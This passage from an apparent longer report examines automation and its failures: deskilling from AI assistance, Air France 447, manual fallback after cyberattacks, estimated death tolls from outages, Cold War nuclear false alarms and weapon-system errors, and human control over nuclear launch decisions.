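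This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it seems. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the periods and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients (Healthcare in Europe, 2025), lower than their unaided rate beforehand. Trials usually show that AI raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 28 years, and the doctors may instead have changed how they looked at the screen.

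*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in doctors' skills. The study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre over three years, half of them with AI. Doctors who already detected many adenomas got better even when working without AI, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that developers of the software were on the research team. Two observational studies that disagree don't settle whether AI weakens doctors' skills.

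Randomised experiments are better at isolating the cause, though so far they cover minutes, not years. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes one in which 168 people answered reading questions. After the researchers took away the AI assistant, people who had used it answered 76 per cent of the final three questions correctly, against 89 per cent for those who had worked unaided. The AI group also skipped more questions. The unaided group had just had more practice, which may explain much of the gap, but Bainbridge's worry was also about lack of practice.

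### Does more automation make recovery worse?

Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. As automation did more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. Both problems were most marked when automation went beyond collecting and analysing information to choosing or carrying out the action.

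The result may not apply to every workplace. In 2020 Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that they had not found this trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator. Experienced crews working together may compensate in ways that people in a laboratory cannot, or the trade-off may be too small to detect in studies with few crews.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. France's accident investigation bureau reconstructed the plane's last minutes from the flight recorders. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time.

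- **2.02.** The captain had just left the cockpit for a planned rest. Two co-pilots flew on at 35,000 feet towards an area of storms.
- **2.10.** Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One co-pilot took over and raised the nose. The other soon remarked that they had lost the speeds. The aircraft climbed steeply and slowed, and at 2.10.51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. It lasted 54 seconds.
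- **2.11.** Reliable speed readings had returned by now, but the aircraft had reached about 38,000 feet and was stalling. The co-pilot kept the nose up. The captain came back at about 2.11.43, when the aircraft was falling at some 10,000 feet a minute.
- **2.12.** The measured airspeed was now so low that the computers rejected it and the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot lowered the nose a little, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The correct action therefore seemed to make things worse.
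- **2.13.** At around 10,000 feet the co-pilot mentioned that he had been pulling back for some time. The captain told him not to climb, but there was too little height left to recover.
- **2.14.** The aircraft hit the ocean at 2.14.28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Everyone aboard died.

The captain had less than three minutes to work out what was happening, and he had not seen how it began. Bainbridge described this problem, in which an operator has to take over without knowing the current state of the system. It is harder to show that the co-pilots had lost skills, because they may never have had them. Investigators found that neither had trained to fly this aircraft manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there.

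The investigators also examined thirteen earlier cases in which airliners lost their speed readings at cruising altitude. The crews kept control in all thirteen, though they generally did not follow the prescribed procedure. In the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning. Most crews can probably take over when an autopilot fails, but the few that can't are enough to cause a disaster.

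### Running a whole service by hand

A city has a different problem, because it may have plenty of skilled people and still not enough. A job that someone has to do around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If P such jobs need filling and each person works h hours a week, the service needs

168 × P / h

people, before allowing for illness or holidays. A hospital patient whose ventilator fails needs someone to squeeze a breathing bag continuously. At 40 hours a week, thirty such patients would need 126 people. For the water utility with forty pumping stations and two technicians, suppose one person can drive between four stations and keep them running. The utility then needs 42 people, or 20 if they all work twelve hours every day. Its two technicians could keep four stations going until they were exhausted.

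Manual fallback faced a real test on 23 December 2015, when hackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment that let control rooms operate the substations remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. More than two months later, staff were still operating some breakers manually.

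Staff at those companies could cope by hand until the repairs were done, so the companies were not over-automated. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway, who analysed the attack for the American electricity industry, warned that utilities which rely more on automation might find this harder. The Ukrainian staff also had a fairly easy task, closing breakers. The national grid was still running and the hackers had not destroyed any large transformers, so nobody had to restart a dead grid or balance supply and demand by hand.

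Staff at water utilities in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023 and Arkansas City, Kansas, in 2024 switched to manual operation after cyberattacks and kept the water flowing. Arkansas City has only about 12,000 people, so its success is weak evidence that a city of several million could do the same.

Hospitals can work without computers for longer, but more slowly. After a ransomware attack in May 2021, Ireland's public health service shut down its computer systems and hospitals went back to pen and paper. They cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took about four months. Electricity, water and most medical equipment still worked, so staff had to take over record-keeping and messaging but not life support.

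No published figures seem to show how many people could run a large city's electricity or water by hand, or for how many days. Official drills rarely last long enough to provide them. American grid standards require operators to test their back-up for a lost control centre for at least two continuous hours every year, and that back-up is usually another computerised control room. Field staff with unusual duties in restarting the grid must have at least two hours of training every two years.

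### Can practice preserve the skill?

As a remedy, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them simulator practice. At one plant she knew of, operators already switched to manual control at night unless managers were there to stop them. A 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues supports her first suggestion. People who briefly took back a monitoring task from the automation were better at spotting its failures afterwards.

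The evidence on warnings and instructions is less encouraging. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even among experts. Training may still reduce it. In a later experiment by Skitka's group, people trained about the bias were less likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions, but they missed as many events as untrained people when the aid gave no alert. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempt to impose accountability had no significant effect.

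The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues suggests that better displays can help if they leave people something to decide. But Bainbridge suggested that if a display is so clear that operators never have to think about the process, they may learn less about it.

Practised handovers work best when there is time for them. If a plant can run safely for several minutes while operators work out what is wrong, they can take over. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The Spanish and Portuguese grid collapsed nearly that fast in April 2025, and manual skill mattered in restarting it.

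Simulators suit jobs that need only a few people. Airlines can retrain every pilot regularly because an airliner needs only two or three at a time. To be sure it could run its system by hand, a utility would also have to practise with the dozens or hundreds of people needed at its pumps and substations, many of whom it no longer employs.

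## How many people die when essential services stop?

When staff cannot run a service by hand, people go without it until engineers repair it, and some may die in the meantime. Measured death tolls range from two after an emergency-call outage to about 3,000 after a hurricane that left much of Puerto Rico without power for months. No outage on record has killed millions, so claims about deaths on that scale are based on models and guesses.

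Most of these tolls are estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected for the same place and season. Unlike a list of known victims, these estimates can include deaths that nobody attributed to the outage.

### The first day

The first people at risk are those who use electrical equipment at home, such as ventilators and oxygen machines. People who run generators or burn fuel indoors also risk carbon monoxide poisoning. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) links four of the eight officially reported deaths to improvised heat, light and power. In tall buildings, people can also lose drinking water or get trapped in lifts. New York buildings with more than six floors need pumps to supply drinking water, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. *Heat-related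 mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* mentions 800 rescues from lifts in the city's 2003 blackout.

*Lights Out* (2012), by Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell, gives the best-known estimate for a city. They fitted a statistical model to daily deaths in New York from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends, and compared its predictions with the deaths on 14 and 15 August 2003. Accidental deaths were 122 per cent above expectation (95 per cent confidence interval 28 to 287) and deaths from disease were 25 per cent above it (12 to 41). That is about 90 extra deaths in New York alone, whereas Baseline's list has three for the entire blackout.

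*Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists researchers' explanations for the deaths, including stairs, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* reports that the risk of death stayed elevated for the rest of the month. This suggests that the blackout killed not only people who would have died within a few days anyway.

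The evidence from Spain is weaker. Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated how many people would have died without the blackout, using the most accurate of three models trained on deaths from 2010 to 2024. They found no clear excess on the day itself, but over three days they estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain (95 per cent credible interval 28 to 300), mostly among women aged 85 or older, and 6 in Portugal (−65 to 73). Over the full week, the Spanish estimate fell to 72 and the true excess could easily have been zero, perhaps because some very frail people died only slightly earlier than they otherwise would have.

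Spain's mortality monitoring service had already produced a similar figure. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 extra deaths over the same three days, with an interval from −35 to 330. Eleven of 162 three-day periods at the same time of year had a larger excess, so a rise of this size occurs fairly often without a blackout. The two teams studied the same deaths, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The blackout probably killed more people than the eight officially reported, but the data do not show how many more.

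### Heat and cold

The weather was mild in Spain that April. A blackout in extreme heat or cold also cuts off air conditioning or heating, and people can die at home within a day or two. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm of February 2021 and the blackout that came with it.

*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compares Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma in 2017 with homes that kept it. Residents of the homes that lost power had about 25 per cent higher odds of dying within seven days, and about 10 per cent higher odds within thirty. Because all the homes were in the same state during the same hurricane, the study comes closer than most to separating the effects of the outage from those of the storm, although the homes that lost power may also have had worse storm damage.

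Brian Stone and colleagues (2023) simulated a five-day heatwave in Phoenix, Arizona, with a complete blackout for two days and a gradual recovery over the next three. They estimated that about 12,800 people would die, nearly one resident in a hundred. Their estimates for Atlanta and Detroit, where summers are cooler, were far lower. No city has been through anything like the Phoenix scenario, and the result depends heavily on how hot homes would become and how many people could leave them. If the true toll were only a quarter of the estimate, about 3,200 people would still die in less than a week.

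### Emergency calls and hospitals

On 18 September 2025 a firewall upgrade at Optus, an Australian telephone company, stopped many customers from reaching Triple Zero, the country's emergency number. According to RNZ (2025), an independent review found that Optus had given its contractor, Nokia, incorrect instructions. Nokia then chose a method that shut down important equipment without redirecting calls. According to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*, the failure lasted more than 14 hours and affected 605 calls, 455 of which apparently never connected.

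A phone that can't use its own network is supposed to connect to another company's. Some did, but Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that switching could take 40 to 60 seconds, during which callers heard only silence. Few people in an emergency would wait that long.

Even this small toll is disputed. Optus first linked four deaths to the failure, and Chisholm, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, gave the Australian government's count as three. After hearing from the police, Optus now says two, and coroners are still investigating. The regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court over 1,005 alleged legal breaches, but this figure is not a count of people harmed.

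If both deaths were due to the failure, about one person died for every 230 calls that did not connect. Australians make roughly 30,000 Triple Zero calls a day, so if none connected for a day, about 130 people might die. Two deaths are far too few to give a reliable rate, but by this estimate, losing emergency calls alone is unlikely to kill thousands of people in a day.

People whose emergency calls fail can also try again. When Telstra, which runs the Triple Zero call service, had a network failure in July 2026, 333 emergency calls failed or dropped. IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Leaves Triple‑Zero Callers Stranded As PM Labels Failure 'Deeply Concerning'* reports that most of the people Telstra managed to reach afterwards no longer needed help, but six still did.

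The best evidence on hospitals comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment. The attacks are deliberate, but a patient is in much the same position if the computers fail by accident. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studies American hospitals using records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. The working-paper version (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and compares them with hospitals elsewhere in the same states. The study looks at patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, so that changes in who came to hospital would not distort the results.

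Those patients were 34 to 38 per cent more likely to die in hospital, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Normally about three in a hundred die, so the increase is roughly one extra death per hundred patients. SecureWorld (2024) puts the total at 42 to 67 extra deaths among Medicare patients over the six years. Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and the researchers found no rise in deaths there.

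Other evidence is patchier. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, but could not combine them into one estimate because the studies measured different things. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports that English hospitals affected by the WannaCry attack in May 2017 had higher mortality scores that year. But Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no rise in deaths during the week of the attack, so the yearly scores may reflect other differences between the hospitals.

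About 500,000 people are in American hospitals on a typical day. If every hospital lost its computers at once and one extra patient in a hundred died, about 5,000 more people would die. This estimate is biased upward because Medicare patients are older than average, but it also leaves out the extra deaths that would occur because no unaffected hospitals nearby could take patients. The closest event to such a failure was in July 2024, when CrowdStrike released a faulty file. Tully and colleagues (2025) detected disruption at 759 American hospitals, though many services recovered within hours. They did not measure deaths.

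### Months without power in Puerto Rico

After the first few days, the causes of death change. Water pumps and sewage works stop as their back-up fuel runs out, people with diabetes or kidney disease can't get insulin or dialysis, and food deliveries eventually fail.

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and wrecked its electricity grid. The last customers waited about eleven months for power. The early official death toll was 64. Kishore and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 households, which reported 38 deaths after the hurricane. Extrapolating to the whole island, they estimated 4,645 extra deaths by the end of the year. The confidence interval was wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the sample included so few deaths.

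In a study commissioned by the government, Santos-Burgoa and colleagues (2018) instead used death registrations and allowed for the many people who had left the island. They estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the end of February 2018 (interval 2,658 to 3,290). *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* cites a later review of all the estimates, which put the number at 3,000 to 3,500. The survey's wide interval includes these other results, so they are compatible with it. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States* says official counts were up to 70 times too low, but that ratio relies on the survey's central figure and falls to about 46 if 2,975 deaths is used instead.

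Nobody can say exactly how many of these deaths the power outage caused, since the hurricane also blocked roads and destroyed homes. In the survey, households had gone without electricity for 84 days on average and without water for 68, and relatives blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care.

### From New York to a whole country

New York had just over 8 million people in 2003 and the United States now has about 340 million. If a national outage of the same length killed the same share of people, the toll would be

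90 × 340/8 ≈ 3,800

The Spanish estimate is lower. It covers about 45 million people, so scaling it to the US population in the same way gives roughly 1,300 deaths, with a range from 200 to 2,300. A day or so without power across the United States might therefore kill thousands of people, though on the Spanish evidence it could well kill fewer than a thousand.

Deaths need not rise in proportion to the number of people affected. New York has more tall buildings than most of the country, and its blackout came in August, so its death rate may overstate the national rate. But New York could get help from places that still had power, while in a national outage every region would need repair crews, generators and fuel at the same time.

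Nor do they have to rise in proportion to the number of days. If N people lose power and h₁ is the extra risk of dying on the first day, h₂ on the second and so on, the toll after T days is

N × (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)

Doubling the length of the outage doubles the number of deaths only if the risk is the same every day. The risk may fall after the first days because the frailest people have already died and others have found generators or moved in with relatives. It may then rise sharply when reserves run out.

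Many of those reserves last for similar times. Batteries at a mobile phone mast often last a few hours. A water tower may hold about a day's supply, and after that the pumps need generators. American hospitals have to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but they don't have to store enough fuel to last that long. Water treatment works often have enough chlorine for a few weeks, but it is no use if the pumps have stopped. Most of the generators run on diesel, and many fuel depots and filling stations need electricity to pump it. A diesel shortage could therefore cause a common-mode failure, stopping hospitals, water pumps and delivery lorries within days of one another.

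Thomas Petermann and colleagues described this sequence for the German parliament in *What Happens During a Blackout* (2011). They concluded that after only a few days the authorities could no longer guarantee essential supplies across the affected area, but did not estimate how many people would die.

Puerto Rico's 2,975 deaths among 3.3 million people over about 160 days work out to 0.56 per 100,000 people a day, the same rate as New York's 90 deaths over two days. The exact match is luck, since power in Puerto Rico came back gradually and the hurricane caused some of the deaths directly. Still, the comparison suggests that a very long outage need not cause a sharp rise in the daily death rate if fuel, food and water keep arriving from outside.

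### Would 90 per cent of Americans die within a year?

Articles about the electricity grid often repeat the claim that a year-long national blackout would kill up to 90 per cent of Americans. They usually attribute the figure to a commission that Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics over a huge area.

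The figure came from *One Second After*, a thriller by William Forstchen in which such an attack disables the country's infrastructure and 90 per cent of the population is dead a year later. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described the plot at a congressional hearing in July 2008, before the novel was published, and asked whether it was realistic. William Graham, the commission's chairman, replied that it was "in the correct range". He explained that a tenth of the population would be 30 million people, probably about as many as could survive in a basically rural economy.

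In 2014, James Woolsey and Peter Pry wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the commission had estimated that up to 90 per cent could die. The commission's 2008 report on infrastructure warned that many people might die for lack of basic necessities, but it did not give that figure.

Graham's reasoning has some historical basis, since the United States had about 31 million people in 1860. But he was describing how many people a rural economy might support, and he didn't calculate how quickly food would run out, what could be repaired or what other countries would send. The comparison with 1860 could be too pessimistic, because modern seeds yield far more, or too optimistic, because farmers then had horses and knew how to work with them. The 90 per cent figure comes from one expert's quick agreement with a novelist, and it shouldn't be used as an estimate.

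### Feeding people without industry

In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (2016), Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues considered a worldwide loss of electricity that also stops the production of fertiliser, pesticide and fuel. They argued that farmers could still grow enough food for everyone if people wasted less of it and used less grain for animal feed and fuel, and if farmers replaced fertiliser with substitutes such as wood ash.

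In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Moersdorf and colleagues, including Denkenberger, later statistically modelled how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat depend on machinery, fertiliser, pesticides and irrigation. They estimated that once stocks ran out, average yields would fall by between a third and a half, depending on the crop. The loss would reach about 75 per cent in some regions with highly industrial farming, including parts of Europe and the Americas.

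This would be a disaster for poor countries that import food, but the United States starts with a large surplus. American farmers harvest over 350 million tonnes of maize a year, which contains roughly five times the calories the population needs. Even after a 75 per cent loss, the maize crop alone would provide slightly more than enough.

Getting the food to people is harder. Most of the grain is a long way from the big cities, whose shops hold only a few days' supply. A basic ration of 0.6 kilograms of grain a day for 340 million people comes to about 200,000 tonnes a day, or 2,000 railway wagons. American railways normally carry far more than that, and their locomotives run on diesel. Preventing starvation would therefore depend on the authorities finding fuel for trains and lorries, getting signals and loading equipment working, and keeping order. Denkenberger's group shows that mass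 starvation is not physically inevitable, but its result assumes more planning and cooperation than there may be after a collapse.

### How long and how wide?

A power outage could kill thousands of people if it lasted a day or two across a country as large as the United States, hit a single desert city for two days in extreme heat, or left a few million people without reliable power for months, as happened in Puerto Rico.

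A death toll in the millions would require a much worse outage than Puerto Rico's. If the whole United States had Puerto Rico's excess death rate for the same five months, about 300,000 people would die. Reaching a million would require a rate more than three times as high. That is quite possible if no fuel or food arrived from outside. The outage would also have to last at least weeks, and probably months, because starvation and disease take time to kill people.

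A fault in automated control is unlikely to cause such a long outage unless it destroys equipment. The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 ended within days or hours partly because automatic protection disconnected lines and generators before they were badly damaged. A fault that kept the grid running while its large transformers burned out could be much worse, because replacing them can take more than a year.

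No automation failure is known to have killed thousands of people on its own by cutting off a service. If everyone affected by the 2003 blackout had faced the same risk as New Yorkers, about 560 people would have died. India's blackout of 31 July 2012 is a possible exception. Overloaded lines disconnected automatically, and some 600 million people were in the area that lost power. At New York's rate, nearly 7,000 of them would have died. The true number was probably much lower, because many households there already had no electricity or were used to long cuts, and power returned to much of the area the same day. No published study seems to have counted the deaths.

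## Could automated warning or weapon systems cause mass deaths by mistake?

A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people within an hour, while a power cut would probably have to last for months to do so. In 1979 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported government estimates that a large Soviet attack would kill 70 million to 160 million Americans. An American launch in response to a false warning could have provoked such an attack. False warnings have occurred many times, though no government has launched a nuclear weapon because of one.

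### Test data, a faulty chip and sunlight

The United States and Canada watch for missile attacks through a joint command, NORAD, whose computers in Colorado combine data from satellites and radars. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars later track the missile. During the Cold War, NORAD passed its analysis to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. A Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, believed the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

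On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a simulation of a massive Soviet attack as if it were real. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes the satellites had not confirmed any launch, and commanders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that engineers were testing software on NORAD's own computers when its output somehow reached the live displays. Early reports had blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

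A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD checked its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s. At about 2.26 a.m. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and seconds later it showed 200. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews still started their engines because SAC's instructions required it after any indication of attack.

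*False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes a false alert in which SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles and the Pentagon's showed 200. A display then showed 220 that had already landed. NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, showed none of them. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, officers rejected the numbers because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were receiving different ones. Even so, SAC did not end its alert until 33 minutes after the first false display. Three days later, NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault on the live system, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

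On one of these occasions, Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, although the original account attributes the alarm to the exercise software, which points to November.

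The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, at a time of high tension. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend that to about 30. The system reported one American launch, then four more.

Petrov judged the alarm false because he thought the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual, though radar could have detected missiles only some minutes later. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) says the satellite probably detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The sun, clouds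 and satellite could line up to produce this reflection near the autumn equinox. The Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite with a different viewing angle as a back-up the following year.

Petrov could not launch anything himself. His reports went up through several levels of command, and Soviet plans generally called for retaliating only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated without waiting. Nobody knows whether war would have followed if Petrov had made the wrong call.

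### Sagan's argument and the reply

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the United States had avoided a nuclear accident partly through luck. He drew on normal accident theory and found dangerous incidents that military organisations had forgotten, hidden or misunderstood. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. They were running a test tape simulating a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. So NORAD had a warning about mixing tests with live operations seventeen years before the alarm of November 1979.

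Sagan also argued that safeguards can create new dangers. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons used to circle near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the base fell silent, the crew could check whether it still existed. One bomber crashed nearby in January 1968, and the conventional explosives in its bombs went off. A nuclear explosion there could have looked like the start of an attack.

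Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people checked the computers' output and prevented any irrevocable step. Brown told Carter that the duty officers had known from the start that the alarm was probably false, though he also called the computer problem "very serious".

This is a good defence of what happened on those nights. A real attack would have shown up on satellites and radars that detect different things, and one faulty chip could not have produced false signals on all of them. But it does not answer Sagan's point that a false alarm could coincide with something real. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines for training, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. The chip failed eleven weeks later. If both had happened on the same night, officers checking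 their sensors during the false alarm would have seen real missile launches.

Precautions on one side can also alarm the other. Journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own on alert, starting a chain reaction. An official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

The United States fixed the faults it found. It moved software testing to a separate $16 million site, changed the format of the line checks and told SAC's duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensors before alerting crews. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), Congress's audit office, GAO, judged these changes adequate for the faults of 1979 and 1980 but noted that no system can cover every exception. In 1985 GAO reported that false events were still occurring.

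### Near misses and the chance of war

A false alarm that ends without war is evidence that alarms happen and that people can reject them. How reassuring the record is depends on which alarms count as real tests. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America from January 1979 to June 1980, and four higher-level conferences to assess a threat. None of these conferences led to a launch.

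Suppose all 147 were equally hard tests. A safeguard that failed 2 per cent of the time would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

0.98^147 ≈ 0.05

The true failure rate was therefore probably lower than 2 per cent. But if only the four higher-level conferences were hard tests, even a safeguard that failed half the time would have had about a 6 per cent chance of passing:

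0.5^4 ≈ 0.06

The same eighteen months are thus compatible with a very good safeguard and a very poor one.

The danger is also greater in a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack. If a is the number of serious false alarms a year, c is the share of the time spent in acute crisis and b is the chance that leaders in a crisis would launch because of one, the yearly risk is roughly

a × c × b

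With two false alarms a year, one week of crisis every ten years and a one-in-ten chance that a false alarm during a crisis leads to a launch, the risk is about 1 in 2,600 a year. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and data from false alarms in quiet years can't improve it much. The formula also assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis. That may be wrong, since forces on alert move around more and officers are quicker to report anything odd.

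### Weapons that fired, and one that did not

Automated weapon systems give their crews even less time. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was in Iranian waters, looking into reports of gunboats attacking merchant ships. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. They fired about four minutes after it appeared on their radar.

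Navy investigators mainly blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of military software, traces part of the error to the 1970s. The Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on paper during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA, had fought to include such an indicator. The computer may also have reassigned the airliner's identification number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have received the American aircraft's altitude.

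In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A third battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery without casualties. These three incidents were a quarter of the Patriot's twelve engagements in the war. The crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Tests had already shown that the software could mistake an aircraft for a missile aimed at the battery's radar, but the manufacturer had not fixed the problem and the Army had not trained operators to expect it.

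At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery failed to fire. An Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, a number with no exact binary form, and it lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each count. After about 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million counts, the error was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

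A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the computer looked for it in the wrong part of the sky.

Ding argues that Dhahran was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the fault and had already written a correction. They had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. Ding's argument seems right, and under Perrow's theory the accident would count as a preventable failure of one component. Ding also claims that a better-run Army could not have prevented it, which is less convincing. A few days earlier, Army officials had warned crews that running the computer for very long periods could cause errors, but had not said how long was too long. An instruction to restart it every few hours would probably have prevented the failure.

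Ding's general explanation is that the American military buys software in a fixed sequence, from requirements through design to testing, so users can comment only when changes have become too expensive. Ding contrasts this with the flight-planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers fixed failures within 12 hours with help from users. This success comes from a single operation, and an error in that software would have endangered far fewer people than an error in a nuclear warning system.

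Ding's explanation only partly fits the nuclear false alarms. GAO blamed the broader problems with NORAD's computers on poor planning and on forcing NORAD's needs to fit a standard machine. But its 1981 report found no link between the purchasing process and the false alarms, which it attributed to faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages.

A conventional weapon that fires by mistake usually kills at most a few hundred people, unless the other side takes the mistake for a deliberate attack and a war follows. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that accidents have often raised tensions between countries, but there are no known cases of accidental war.

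### Human control in 2026

No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to let an AI system decide whether to launch. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Congress then wrote into its defence act for 2025 that AI should not undermine the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a country keeps to these declarations.

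Russia has made no equally explicit promise. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders. If the system lost contact with them and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit orders to the missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to appeal most to countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate. They also think automation could reduce accidents and give leaders more time if engineers use it well.

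A rule about who makes the final decision would not have prevented any of the three alarms, because people were already in charge and the information they received was wrong. If AI helps produce that information, it may be harder to check. In 1980, officers could see that 2, 200 and 2,020 made no sense as a sequence, but a written assessment from an AI system might look coherent even when it is wrong. The head of US Strategic Command said in 2024 that AI would help its staff sort through data but must never make the decision. Automation bias could still blur that distinction in practice.

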